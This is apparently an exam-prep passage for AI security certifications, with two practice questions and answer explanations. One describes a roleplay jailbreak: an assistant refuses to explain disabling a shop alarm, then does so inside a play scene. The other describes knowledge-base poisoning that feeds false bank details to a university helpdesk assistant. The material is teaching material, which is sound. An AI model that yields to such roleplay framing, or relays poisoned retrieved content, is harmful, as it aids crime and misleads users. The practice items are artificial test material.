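If nothing in the exam's list fits, the candidate should turn to the framework named in the exam objectives, using the edition whose headings most resemble those objectives. If the exam names no framework, the ordinary meaning of the words is the best guide.

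**Question 7.** An assistant with no system prompt refuses to explain how to disable a shop's alarm. The user then asks for a scene in a play that gives the same explanation, and the assistant writes it. Which category does this belong to?

- A. Data poisoning
- B. Jailbreaking
- C. Model theft
- D. Prompt injection

Under NIST's definitions, the answer is B, because the question includes the phrase "no system prompt". D is the closest alternative, but it is wrong because without a system prompt there are no trusted instructions to exploit.

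Under OWASP's list, the answer is D, because OWASP's definition depends on the effect and the play got the model past a refusal. B describes the attack well, but it isn't one of OWASP's headings.

On SecAI+, B is the better answer because CompTIA lists the two terms separately and the user wanted forbidden text. The AWS list also includes jailbreaking by name, so B is the better answer there too. A candidate who learned only that SecAI+ "uses OWASP" would choose D and probably lose the mark.

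**Question 8.** A university's helpdesk assistant answers from a document store. An attacker uses a contractor's login to add a page with false bank details for tuition payments. The page contains no instructions to the assistant, which retrieves it and gives students the details. Which category does this attack belong to?

- A. Indirect prompt injection
- B. Jailbreaking
- C. Data and model poisoning
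- D. Model extraction

The answer is A under NIST's taxonomy, which puts poisoned knowledge bases in that category. The deciding clue is that the assistant retrieved the page while in use. C is wrong because the attacker never touched any training data.

Under OWASP's 2026 list, the answer is C, because that entry also covers data a system retrieves. The clue is now that the page has false bank details but "no instructions", which also rules out A.

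SecAI+ settles this question less clearly than the one about the play. Its list includes data poisoning but doesn't specify whether retrieved documents count, so the candidate has to rely on OWASP and choose poisoning. On the AWS exam, "poisoning" is again the most likely answer, whichever of the two meanings AWS intends. If an exam offers "RAG poisoning" or "knowledge base poisoning", that option is better than A or C because it identifies where the false page was.
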